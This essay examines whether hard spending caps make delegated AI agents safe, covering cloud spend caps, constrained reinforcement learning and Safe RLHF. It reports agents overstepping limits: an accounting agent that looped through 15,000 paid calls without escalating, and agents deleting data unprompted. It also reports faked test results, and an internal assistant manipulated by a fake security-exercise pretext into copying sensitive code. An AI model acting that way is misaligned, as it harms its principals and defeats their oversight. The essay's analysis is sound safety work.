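# Do hard budgets make delegated AI agents safe, or move the harm elsewhere?

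## What is a hard budget, and what is it meant to protect?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own steps. It may search the web, write and run code, call other companies' services and pay for things. The person or organisation that gives it the task is its principal. Principals commonly limit an agent's monthly spending, running time, calls to outside tools, or tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write, and that their suppliers charge for). A hard budget is a limit that a system outside the agent enforces by blocking further use once the agent reaches it, even in the middle of a task. A soft budget only triggers a warning, or penalises overspending without preventing it.

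A hard budget is appealing partly because the principal can set one without understanding the agent or predicting what it will do. The principal only has to decide how much loss it can accept. It is less clear whether this makes delegation safe, since an agent can do a lot of damage while using almost none of its budget.

### A purchasing agent and its limits

Suppose a small firm has an agent keep its workshop stocked. The agent can visit suppliers' websites, compare prices and place orders. Each month it may spend up to $2,000 on orders and use up to five million tokens for its own reasoning. The firm's card issuer adds up the payments, and the company that supplies the model adds up the tokens. Each acts as a meter, which here means whatever counts use of a capped resource. A meter counts nothing else, so if the agent buys the wrong toner for $80, the card issuer records $80, just as it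 would for the right toner.

The agent picks its actions by a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. In an agent built on a language model, this rule comes from training rather than being written by hand. Training adjusts the model so that its behaviour earns more reward, a numerical score for how well it did. The purchasing agent might earn reward for orders that arrive on time and at a low price.

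Its two limits cover different things. The token limit applies to what *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the internal budget, the computation used by the agent's own reasoning. If the agent generates c₁ tokens at its first step, c₂ at its second and so on, the total must not exceed some number B. The external budget covers what the agent's actions commit in the world, such as money, time and inventory, and it generally has several dimensions, each with its own limit. In *BAGEN*'s simulated warehouse, built from real business data, an agent makes twelve rounds of decisions over 24 weeks under limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. Improving one dimension can worsen another. More stock raises revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing provides cash now but requires repayments later. The workshop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the firm caps only dollars, paper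 bought at a bulk discount may fill its corridor.

A budget of "$2,000 a month" is ambiguous. It could be a per-case constraint, which must hold in every month, or an average constraint, which applies to expected spending and lets a cheap month offset an expensive one. An agent that spends $1,000 in each of eleven months and $13,000 in the twelfth averages exactly $2,000, so it satisfies the average constraint but breaks the per-case constraint by $11,000 in the last month.

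### Limits learned in training and limits enforced at run time

Saying that an agent "has a budget" can mean two quite different things. In the first, the limit is part of training. A cost function counts something undesirable, such as dollars spent or a "safety cost" for damaging acts, and training adjusts the policy until the cost stays under the limit, usually on average (the standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process). After deployment, the limit remains only as a learned tendency of the policy, so nothing prevents the agent from exceeding it in a situation where that tendency fails.

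The other arrangement acts while the agent is running. The card issuer declines any payment that would take the month's total past $2,000, however thrifty or reckless the agent is. This limit doesn't change the agent's policy, so an agent that doesn't know about it will choose purchases as before until a payment fails, and may try to overspend every month. An agent trained to stay under a limit may do so even when nothing would block the extra spending. A principal can use both training and a run-time limit, but only the run-time limit is a hard budget.

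### The case for a cap

A hard budget limits the loss whatever the cause. The firm can cap its bill without predicting whether an overrun will come from a bug, a misread instruction, a malicious web page or a thief, and without first building a separate defence against each.

A hard budget can limit losses from stolen credentials, whereas better training of the agent cannot, because the thief never uses the agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who take over companies' access to language models and leave them with fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a single day. A cap on the account would stop the charges, provided that it covers everything the stolen credentials can buy and that the thief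 cannot raise it.

Another reason to cap tokens in particular is that a language-model agent uses some at every step. A token cap therefore limits how many steps the agent can take, and so limits any harm that builds up step by step.

Warnings do this job badly because they come late. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the activity log records a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. Customers can set up an automatic block based on the budget figures, but it can't act until AWS updates them. In the meantime, a burst of use on a stolen key can continue for hours, which one practitioner estimated was long enough to account for an entire $14,000 bill.

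In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (3 October 2026), the software developer Simon Willison argues that services that charge by use should, by default, cut customers off and return errors once they have spent the month's budget. Soft caps "will not cut it", he writes, because someone who sleeps through a midnight warning can wake to find that several thousand more dollars have gone. He links the need for hard caps to coding agents, which have made it much easier to start programs that cost money to run. To the objection that businesses do not want their applications to fail because of a budget, he replies that he expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. For the rest, he proposes a prominent checkbox that removes the cap and makes the customer responsible for the charges.

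That expectation is a guess about other people's preferences, and Willison offers no survey to support it. It seems right for a hobby project, but an online shop that goes offline on its busiest day of the year could easily lose more than $10,000 in sales. His argument for making the cap the default is stronger, because a runaway bill does most harm to people who did not expect it, who are also the least likely to look for a cap in the settings. A shop that doesn't want the cap can turn it off by ticking a box.

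### Caps as products in 2026

Both cloud providers that Willison discusses had introduced caps in the months before he wrote. Shruthi Nambi (2026) announced Google Cloud's Spend Caps as a public preview on 28 July in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. The intended targets include runaway models and infinite loops. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. Customers can cap four services, including the Gemini models and Google's platform for building agents. When spending reaches the cap, Google blocks new use of that service but leaves data and other services alone, and the customer can lift the block with a click. To set a hard budget rather than a soft one, customers choose "Spend cap enforcement" instead of "Alerts only" (Google Cloud, *Manage spend cap budgets*). To act within minutes, the system uses estimated costs at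 list prices instead of waiting for the final bill. Spending can still exceed the limit, and the customer pays for the overrun.

AWS followed on 16 September with a monthly limit on a whole project, so far available to a limited number of customers. At the limit, AWS stops everything in the project. It keeps the data, but deletes it permanently if the customer does nothing for 90 days. Customers can also switch on gentler, earlier controls. About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS stops new resources from starting; at about five days it pauses idle ones, and at about four days the most expensive active ones. The lowest possible limit is $20 or a conservative estimate of the month's likely spending, whichever is greater, so a customer with many resources running must stop some before setting a low limit. AWS explains the minimum by saying that hitting a limit is "a disruptive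 experience". It recommends the feature for experiments, learning and test environments, and for live systems only where a brief pause is acceptable, which concedes a fair part of the objection that Willison dismissed.

The web-hosting company Vercel now takes a customer's public sites offline by default once metered spending reaches a set amount (*Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default*). It made the change in response to customer feedback.

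### The $50,000 accounting agent

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security-response business. A global financial-services provider, which Churchill does not name, had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it direct access to read and change internal billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. It kept trying new corrections instead of stopping or passing the problem to a person, and each attempt made another burst of paid calls to outside software. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, the agent made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

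Those figures come to roughly $3 a call and more than four calls a second. At a steady pace, a $500 cap that checked each call before it went out would have ended the loop after about 150 calls, within the first minute. Each minute of delay in enforcement would have added $800 or more, so a cap that took five minutes to act would have left a bill of around $5,000, far over the limit but about a tenth of what the agent ran up.

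The disrupted transactions were not part of the bill, but a cap would probably have shortened the disruption because, in this case, the attempts that did the damage also cost money. It could not have prevented the first bad change to a live record. To prevent such changes, Churchill recommends giving the agent narrower authority. If an agent can only propose corrections to a ledger, and a person or a second check applies them, it cannot damage live data however long it loops.

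### Four places where harm can land

The accounting case had at least two kinds of victim, the provider's bank balance and whoever was on the other end of those transactions. More generally, the harm from delegated work can land in four places, and the purchasing agent could manage all of them:

1. On the counted resource. The agent orders forty chairs instead of four, and the money is gone.
2. On the principal's other interests. The order is well within the limit, but the agent has pasted the firm's customer list into a supplier's web form.
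3. On outsiders. The agent reserves stock at five small shops to compare delivery dates, then cancels four of the orders.
4. On the task itself. The limit stops the agent halfway through the month's order, and the workshop has printers but no ink.

The less visible kinds of harm are common enough that there are published collections of incidents. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security vendor Cyera reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents and verified 344 in which agents had damaged organisations between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of them without any outside attacker. The outcomes it lists include runaway spending, deleted databases, service outages and unauthorised financial operations. Cyera classes 30 incidents as service or physical disruption, including robotaxis that froze in large numbers and stranded their passengers. It classes another 23 as hidden failures of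 integrity, such as invented records that passed for real data and faked test results that concealed broken code. The clearest pattern it found was coding agents deleting things without being told to. Cyera sells protection against such events and could count only those that became public, so its figures are better evidence of the kinds of harm than of how often each occurs.

Many of these acts cost little. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it a key to an outside account they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting site the company had approved, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code to that account. A few copying commands would add very little to spending, so a budget large enough for the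 assistant's ordinary work would have allowed them.

The cap itself can harm the task. Lin and colleagues cut off any run that exceeds its token cap and count it as a failure, however close it was to finishing. The AWS control that pauses expensive resources can do more damage, because AWS cannot pause reserved capacity for running an AI model and deletes the reservation instead. If the customer had adapted the model to its own data, the adapted version is deleted too, and the customer has to train it again.

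Whether a hard budget makes delegation safe therefore depends on which of the four harms it reduces. Apart from overruns, it limits loss of the counted resource almost by definition. It can increase harm to the task whenever the agent would otherwise have used more than the limit allows. Its effect on the principal's other interests and on outsiders varies. A budget limits damage that grows with every paid call, as in the accounting loop, but not the damage from a single deletion that uses little of the budget. An agent that runs short of the capped resource may also turn to other means that nobody is counting.

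## How is an agent trained to stay within a budget?

Training searches for the policy that earns the agent the most reward while keeping a cost, counted separately from the reward, at or below a limit d.

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts this in mathematical form. It describes a task as a set of situations, called states, together with the actions available in each state and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. Every action brings some reward and some cost. If J_R is the total reward that a policy earns per episode on average, and J_C is its average total cost, the problem is:

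maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d

Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book. The approach has since become the prevalent one in safe reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026). If the cost is 1 when an episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise, J_C is the probability of failure.

The limit on J_C applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode may exceed it. It is much harder to train a policy to stay within a limit at every step, and designers often enforce such a limit with a filter outside the policy, as Kushwaha and colleagues note.

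### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent faces the same choice in every episode. A careful action gives reward 6 at cost 1, and a fast action gives reward 10 at cost 5. The limit d is 3.

An agent that always takes the same action must choose the careful one, which earns 6, because the fast action costs 5 and the limit is 3. It can do better by mixing the two. If it takes the fast action in a fraction p of episodes, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average cost is 1 + 4p. The best policy takes each action half the time, which brings the average cost to exactly 3 and the average reward to 8. This fits Altman's theory, in which the best policy in a finite CMDP never needs to remember past states but may need to choose actions at random.

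| Limit d | Share of fast actions | Average reward | Average cost | Price of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 100% | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The price is the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 lifts the reward from 8 to 9, so the price is 1. Above 5 the limit does nothing, because the agent already takes the fast action every time and has no use for more. (Below 1 no policy can meet the limit at all.)

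### Replacing the limit with a price

This example is easy to solve by hand, but a policy in the form of a large neural network is not. The usual method turns the limit into a charge, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the non-negative weight on cost. While λ is fixed, no action can change the term λd, so the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which each action is worth its reward minus λ times its cost. At λ = 0.5 the careful action is worth 5.5 and the fast one 7.5, so the agent always chooses the fast one. At λ = 2 they are worth 4 and 0, so it always chooses the careful one. They are worth the same amount, 5, only at λ = 1, where a mixture is as good as either action alone.

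Nobody knows the right price in advance, so training searches for the policy and the price together. It repeats three steps:

1. Keep λ fixed and improve the policy a little, counting reward minus λ times cost.
2. Run the policy and estimate its average cost J_C.
3. Keep the policy fixed and update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a small step size.

If the agent is over its limit, the penalty on each unit it spends rises in proportion to the excess. If it is under, the penalty falls, but never below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the agent for spending.

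Suppose α = 0.15 and, for simplicity, the agent always chooses whichever action is currently worth more. At λ = 0 it chooses the fast action and is 2 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.3. After three more fast rounds, λ reaches 1.2. Now the careful action is worth 4.8 and the fast one 4, so the agent switches. It is then 2 under the limit, so λ drops to 0.9 and the agent switches back to the fast action. From then on, λ alternates between 0.9 and 1.2 and the agent alternates between its two actions. The average cost over each pair of rounds is 3, equal to the limit, although no single round has a cost of 3. With d = 4, the agent settles into three fast rounds for every careful one.

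In the example, searching over λ leads to the best policy under the original limit. For a given λ, the highest value L can reach is the larger of 6 + 2λ (always careful) and 10 − 2λ (always fast). This maximum is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 8, which is also the highest reward any policy can get within the limit. Altman proved that the lowest maximum of L equals the highest reward within the limit for finite CMDPs under mild conditions, a property known as strong duality. A policy restricted to what one neural network can represent may not satisfy those conditions, so in deep learning the theorem is a reason to try the method but does not guarantee the result.

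### A fixed penalty is not a limit

Designers often skip the third step and penalize cost at a constant rate. This is simpler, but it does not impose a limit. In the example, the agent is always fast when the penalty is 0.9, with an average cost of 5, and always careful when it is 1.1, with an average cost of 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two has the same value, so training does not push the agent towards an average cost of 3. The correct penalty is 1 whether the limit is 3 or 4, so the agent cannot learn from it which limit the principal chose.

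A fixed penalty can also stop working when the rewards change. Suppose the reward for the fast action rises from 10 to 12. With a penalty of 1.1, the fast action is now worth 6.5 and the careful action 4.9, so an agent that trains on the new rewards switches to the fast action, and its average cost rises from 1 to 5. The multiplier rule would have raised the penalty to 1.5 and kept the average cost at 3.

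Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue generally against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In one experiment, they trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. The smaller ones gave averages of about 50% to 54%, and the larger ones gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, 15 reached the target. The classifier was then 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target.

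They concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked, so the experiment mainly shows that a limit is easier to tune. But some problems, such as the two-action example, have no suitable coefficient, and Ramirez and colleagues prove this for a similar problem. They also object that penalties make developers less accountable. A developer who raises d visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes it but can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold, so a firm that just wants its agent to be thrifty probably doesn't need a constraint.

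### Why the best policy uses the whole budget

In the table, the agent spends exactly 3 when the limit is 3 and exactly 4 when it is 4. This is an example of complementary slackness, the general result that λ(J_C − d) = 0 at the optimum. Either the multiplier λ is zero or the policy spends the whole budget.

This holds because an agent can mix policies. Suppose the best policy within the limit left some budget unspent, and another policy with a higher average cost would earn more reward. The agent could follow the second policy in a small enough fraction of episodes to raise its average reward while keeping its average cost under d, so the first policy was not the best one. The best policy therefore leaves budget unspent only if no policy earns more at any cost, and in that case extra budget would not increase reward and its price is zero.

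The multiplier rule gives the same result. If λ settles above zero, its update must be zero, which happens only when J_C equals d.

When a budget limits how well an agent can do, optimisation predicts that the agent will spend nearly all of it. The agent may still be malfunctioning, but the spending alone doesn't show that. If a firm trains its purchasing agent under a limit of $2,000 a month and the agent averages $1,990, the firm can't tell from that figure whether the money was well spent. It would learn more by changing the limit and retraining the agent. If the original limit was preventing useful spending, a higher one should bring better results, while a wasteful agent might spend the extra money and achieve nothing.

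When the cost measures harm, training can lead an agent to cause as much harm as the limit allows. If a robot may touch hazards 25 times per episode on average, and avoiding them slows it down, the best policy touches them 25 times on average. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the cost limit as a setpoint, the engineering term for a target value such as the temperature set on a thermostat. A principal should therefore set the limit, d, at a level of harm it would accept as routine. If it chooses the most harm it could tolerate in an emergency, training will tend to produce that much every day. The penalty also applies only to the cost in the formula, so training doesn't discourage other harms unless the reward happens to include them.

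### Prices that react too late

While λ stays above zero, it equals the running total of past excesses multiplied by α. Control engineers call this integral control, and its weakness is that it reacts late. When the agent's cost first goes over the limit, the total is still small and λ is too low to have much effect. By the time λ is high enough, a large total has built up, so λ stays high after the cost has come down. Stooke and colleagues saw cost and λ oscillate throughout training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind. Earlier proofs that the method converges assumed that λ changes more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

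Their remedy is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It sets the price from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × running total + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The three K's are adjustable weights. The proportional term responds to the current excess without waiting for a total to build up. The derivative term raises the penalty while cost is still rising towards the limit and ignores decreases. The formula keeps the running total because it removes any small excess that would otherwise persist. The formula reduces to the basic rule when K_P and K_D are zero.

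Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. In one task, a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, and the basic rule made its safety violations oscillate at each of four limits. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high. A much larger step size in the basic rule also removed the oscillations but lowered the reward, apparently because the penalty swung between extremes and interrupted learning.

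The weights also need tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, warns that the multiplier oscillates if the proportional weight is too large and adjusts slowly if it is too small. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the correct multiplier also becomes ten times larger, so weights that worked before may no longer work. Stooke and colleagues propose an automatic rescaling to handle this.

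*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that PID is still sensitive to its weights. The paper's method estimates the disturbances caused by policy changes and noisy measurements, and adjusts the penalty on cost to compensate. It also sets the initial limit at the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it to the required limit, d, so the penalty doesn't have to force the whole reduction at once. In tests, the method broke the limit up to 74% less often than earlier methods.

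### Checking the limit at every update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, checks the limit each time it changes the policy, whereas the basic method adjusts a penalty and relies on further training to change the policy in response. CPO considers only policies close to the current one, predicts the reward and budget use of each, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within the limit, d. If the chosen change still appears to exceed the limit, CPO makes the change smaller.

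Since predictions can be wrong, Achiam and colleagues also bounded the error. Starting from a policy within the limit, the new policy's true cost is at most:

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

In this formula, δ is the greatest average difference allowed between the old and new policies, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later step count slightly less than the one before. The term ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. Because ε shrinks as the two policies become more alike, the excess is smaller than that multiplier suggests, but a formal guarantee of "near" compliance may still allow a sizeable overrun.

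CPO needs more computation than the basic method and depends on good estimates of cost. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in the 2019 comparison on Safety Gym, and the field has largely stayed with them. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes them as dominant among approaches that learn without a model of their environment, and *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds them the most represented family of constrained-optimisation methods. The 2026 paper adds that learning-based methods guarantee safety only once training has converged, and even then the guarantee is only probabilistic. An agent that learns by spending real money can therefore overspend many times before it learns to stay within its budget.

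### Telling the agent its budget

All these methods train a policy for one limit. If the firm changed its monthly budget from $2,000 to $1,500, it would have to train the agent again. A budgeted Markov decision process avoids this by adding the remaining budget to the state. The policy can then act differently with $1,800 left than with $50 left, and one policy can serve many budgets.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents built on language models. The agents wrote code to carry out everyday digital tasks in simulated apps, under a budget of steps, tokens or calls to the apps. Each episode began with a budget drawn at random from six values. After every turn the software subtracted what the agent had used and stated the remainder in plain text.

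Telling an agent the size of its budget was not enough. Without further training, the larger of two models finished only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller finished 19%. After training with penalties for overspending, agents completed more tasks within budget and complied with the limit more often, including at budgets not used in training.

In one version, Lamb and colleagues gave each budget its own multiplier. Under a single limit on average spending, an agent could break its tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. They instead limited how often the agent may overspend at each budget b, and updated the price by the familiar rule:

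λ_b ← max(0, λ_b + β(p_b − δ))

Here p_b is the share of attempts that overspend, δ is the share allowed and β is the step size. Complementary slackness applies to this limit too, so if the penalty for overspending settles above zero, the agent overspends exactly as often as it is allowed to. In that case, a designer who allows overspending on 5% of attempts should expect it to happen that often. The penalty was also capped so that a task completed over budget would never score below a failure within budget. Once the penalty reaches that cap, it can no longer rise, and the limit is again enforced by a fixed penalty.

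A fixed penalty for overspending can also fail to discourage it. Training compared eight attempts at the same task under the same budget and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If all eight overspent, they all received the same penalty, which did not affect the comparison. Lamb and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows with the size of the overrun, so that a small overrun scores better than a large one.

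Training under a hard budget, where every attempt is stopped at the limit, worked less well than letting the agent run on and giving it no reward for a late success. Agents trained with the cut-off fell 7.6 percentage points short of the best method on average, against 3.3 points for agents allowed to run on. An agent that is always stopped at its limit in training gets no practice beyond that point, and its perfect record of staying within budget doesn't show whether it would stop by itself. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run, so the ranking of the methods could change.

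The trained agents also made more app calls in each step. They averaged around 1.9 calls per step under a budget of 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 under a budget of 32, while an agent trained on task success alone made about one. The instructions had recommended combining calls, and here that was a sensible way to save steps. But the budget counted steps and not calls, and the agents adapted by fitting more calls into each step.

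No method produced perfect compliance. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget in deployment still needs a cut-off, which means that training does not replace a hard budget there.

### From robots to language models

The same scheme can limit harmful answers from a chatbot. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

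In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model, which measures what the budget limits. Each prompt and response is one episode, and both models score the completed response. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. It also penalises the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, because pursuing reward alone tends to make its responses worse.

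This limit makes sense only if zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from two kinds of label, one for which of two responses is safer and one for whether each response is safe or unsafe. Comparisons alone would only rank the responses. The safe and unsafe labels push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

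Training uses the same loop as the two-action example, alternating between updating the language model and updating λ. It estimates J_C with a moving average of recent cost scores. It updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive without the max in the basic rule. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses much the same method to train models that handle images as well as text. Developers have since varied almost every part of the scheme. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

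If somewhat more harmful responses would score as more helpful, the limit has a positive Lagrange multiplier. By complementary slackness, the best model's average harm score is then exactly zero, the highest the limit allows. Any error in estimating that average could leave the true average above the limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by requiring the average cost during training, plus a margin for sampling error, to stay below the limit. They then test the finished model on prompts kept out of training, and release it only if they can be confident that its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns no model. This protects against unlucky samples, but the average can stay within the limit even if a few responses are very unsafe. The guarantee also depends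 on the accuracy of the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues train theirs only on comparisons, which determine the differences between scores but not their absolute values, so it is less clear in their version that a cost of zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

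## Do trained agents keep to the budget, and what does an average hide?

Agents that train under a limit often exceed it, sometimes by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues counted how often this happened throughout training. In one of their tasks, CarButton, a simulated car must press buttons while avoiding hazards, and the published figures imply a cost limit of 25 per episode. With the basic multiplier rule, the car broke the limit in 90% of episodes, at an average cost of 84. With the PID rule, it did so in 85%, at an average cost of 69. With the new controller, it did so in 50%, at an average cost of 34, which is still over the limit.

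Results varied widely with the learning algorithm and the task. The figures above come from agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues combined the same three rules with two other algorithms, the car broke the limit in about 99% of episodes under every rule. A four-legged robot that learned the same task with PPO broke it in fewer than 1% of episodes, also under every rule. The robot's average cost was 7 or less, so the limit probably made little difference to it, and a low violation rate like this may only mean that the limit was easy to meet.

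### A race car that hardly moves

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested other constrained methods on Level 1 of FormulaOne, a simulated race around a walled track with 200 road barriers. The limit was 25 time steps in contact with a barrier or wall per 1,000-step episode. After a million steps of training, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O averaged 45.1, 46.9 and 133.0 steps in contact. Each method had three training runs, and all nine runs exceeded the limit. An agent trained without a limit averaged 217, so the constraint still reduced contact.

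Changing the limit had a similar partial effect. On level 2, where the barriers cluster around the checkpoints, a Lagrangian agent trained with limits of 15, 25 and 35 ended with average costs of 33.8, 40.7 and 49.6. (It also earned a bonus for frames that an image model rated as good driving.) Each tighter limit lowered the cost, but the agent still ended about 15 to 19 above its limit. Two of the three figures come from a single run each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

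The lower costs also don't show that the constrained agents drove more carefully. In 1,000 test episodes on level 2, no agent completed the first of the seven stages. Across six methods, average cost and distance travelled had a correlation of 0.98. The agent without a limit covered 5.7 units of distance at a cost of 342, while the Lagrangian agent with the image bonus covered 1.9 units at a cost of 22. Distance doesn't explain everything, since four of the methods travelled about equally far and their costs still differed by a factor of 2.5. But much of the reduction came from driving less, so the agents did less harm at the barriers but also made less progress on the task.

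### A limit that no policy could meet

Sometimes the limit itself is the problem. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained agents to run a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels, using as little electricity as possible while keeping the temperature within comfort bounds. They measured discomfort in degree-hours, the number of degrees outside the bounds multiplied by the hours spent there, and set the limit at zero. Over 14-day test periods, two Lagrangian agents averaged 7.49 and 12.65 degree-hours.

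No policy could have reached zero discomfort, because an episode could begin with the house already too cold or too warm, and the heat pump could not cool it. The multiplier λ therefore rose during training, and it could not fall again because discomfort is never negative. It reached its ceiling of 100 in all ten runs. From then on, the agents trained under a fixed penalty at that value, which the designers had chosen as a technical safeguard.

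Compared with agents trained under a fixed penalty of 2, the two Lagrangian agents trained under this penalty used 33% and 30% more electricity and reduced discomfort by 43% and 11%. A principal who wants a limit of zero should first check that some policy can meet it. If none can, the agent's behaviour will depend on the maximum penalty rather than on the limit.

### How often, and by how much

Researchers measure overspending in two main ways. The violation rate is the share of episodes that exceed the limit. The excess cost is the average amount above the limit, where episodes within the limit count as zero. The two are related:

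excess cost = violation rate × average overrun in the episodes that exceed the limit

An agent can therefore break its limit less often than another and still have the same excess cost. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, using agents that adapt to a new task by processing a record of their earlier attempts, without further training. In two tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running but incurs cost above a speed limit that it has to discover. Both agents in the table received their remaining budget as an input at every step. The second, A-Lag, also had a multiplier that rose after each episode over budget and fell after each episode under it.

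| Task | Agent | Violation rate | Average overrun | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | about 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 | about 2.0 |

In Ant, A-Lag broke the limit about half as often as the other agent but overran it by twice as much when it did, so the two tied on excess cost. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag broke the limit more often but had a lower excess cost. When Kwon and colleagues switched on the multiplier in Ant, A-Lag's violation rate fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but its excess cost rose from 1.56 to 2.23.

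The right measure depends on the harm. If any breach has the same consequence, as when a late payment voids a contract, the violation rate is the better measure. If the harm is just the money overspent, excess cost is better. Neither is enough when large overruns do disproportionate damage, because the violation rate ignores the size of an overrun and excess cost treats one overrun of 100 the same as a hundred overruns of 1.

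### What an average permits

An agent can also meet a limit on its average cost and still do serious harm in some episodes. In the two-action example, half of the best policy's episodes had a cost of 5, above the limit of 3. For a more extreme case, suppose an agent has zero cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 2,500 in the other 1%. Its average cost is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, so it meets a limit of 25. An agent with a cost of 26 in every episode fails the same limit, although its worst episode is only about a hundredth as bad as the first agent's.

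Ordinary testing could easily miss a catastrophe. Fifty test episodes have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing none, which would make the agent's measured cost zero. A tester would need about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Real agents show milder versions of this pattern. On FormulaOne level 2, two runs of a basic Lagrangian method averaged 10.7 in tests, less than half the limit of 25, but 14 of their 100 test episodes exceeded 25 and two exceeded 100. Three runs of the PID method averaged 23.2, also under the limit, but 13 of their 150 episodes exceeded 100 and accounted for more than a third of the total cost. Only one of the three PID runs met the limit on its own, so the average hid differences between training runs as well as between episodes.

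Zhang and colleagues report something similar for a simulated swimming robot. Four finished policies had average costs between 17 and 22, which is within the limit if this task used the same limit as CarButton, 25. They still exceeded the limit in 12% to 38% of episodes.

Averaging discards timing too. Tetteh and Fleming tried adding an early warning to the multiplier rule. An image model scored frames of the race by their resemblance to descriptions such as a car about to crash. But the rule used only the average score over each 20,000 steps of training, so even a perfect warning could not have taught the agent when to brake. Removing the warning would have changed λ by less than 0.0004 in any run. (The warning was also poor, since the scores did not rise before collisions.)

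### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

When a company sets an average limit on its own spending, it gains from a cheap month and pays for an expensive one. With a chatbot, though, one person may receive an unusually safe answer while someone else receives a dangerous one.

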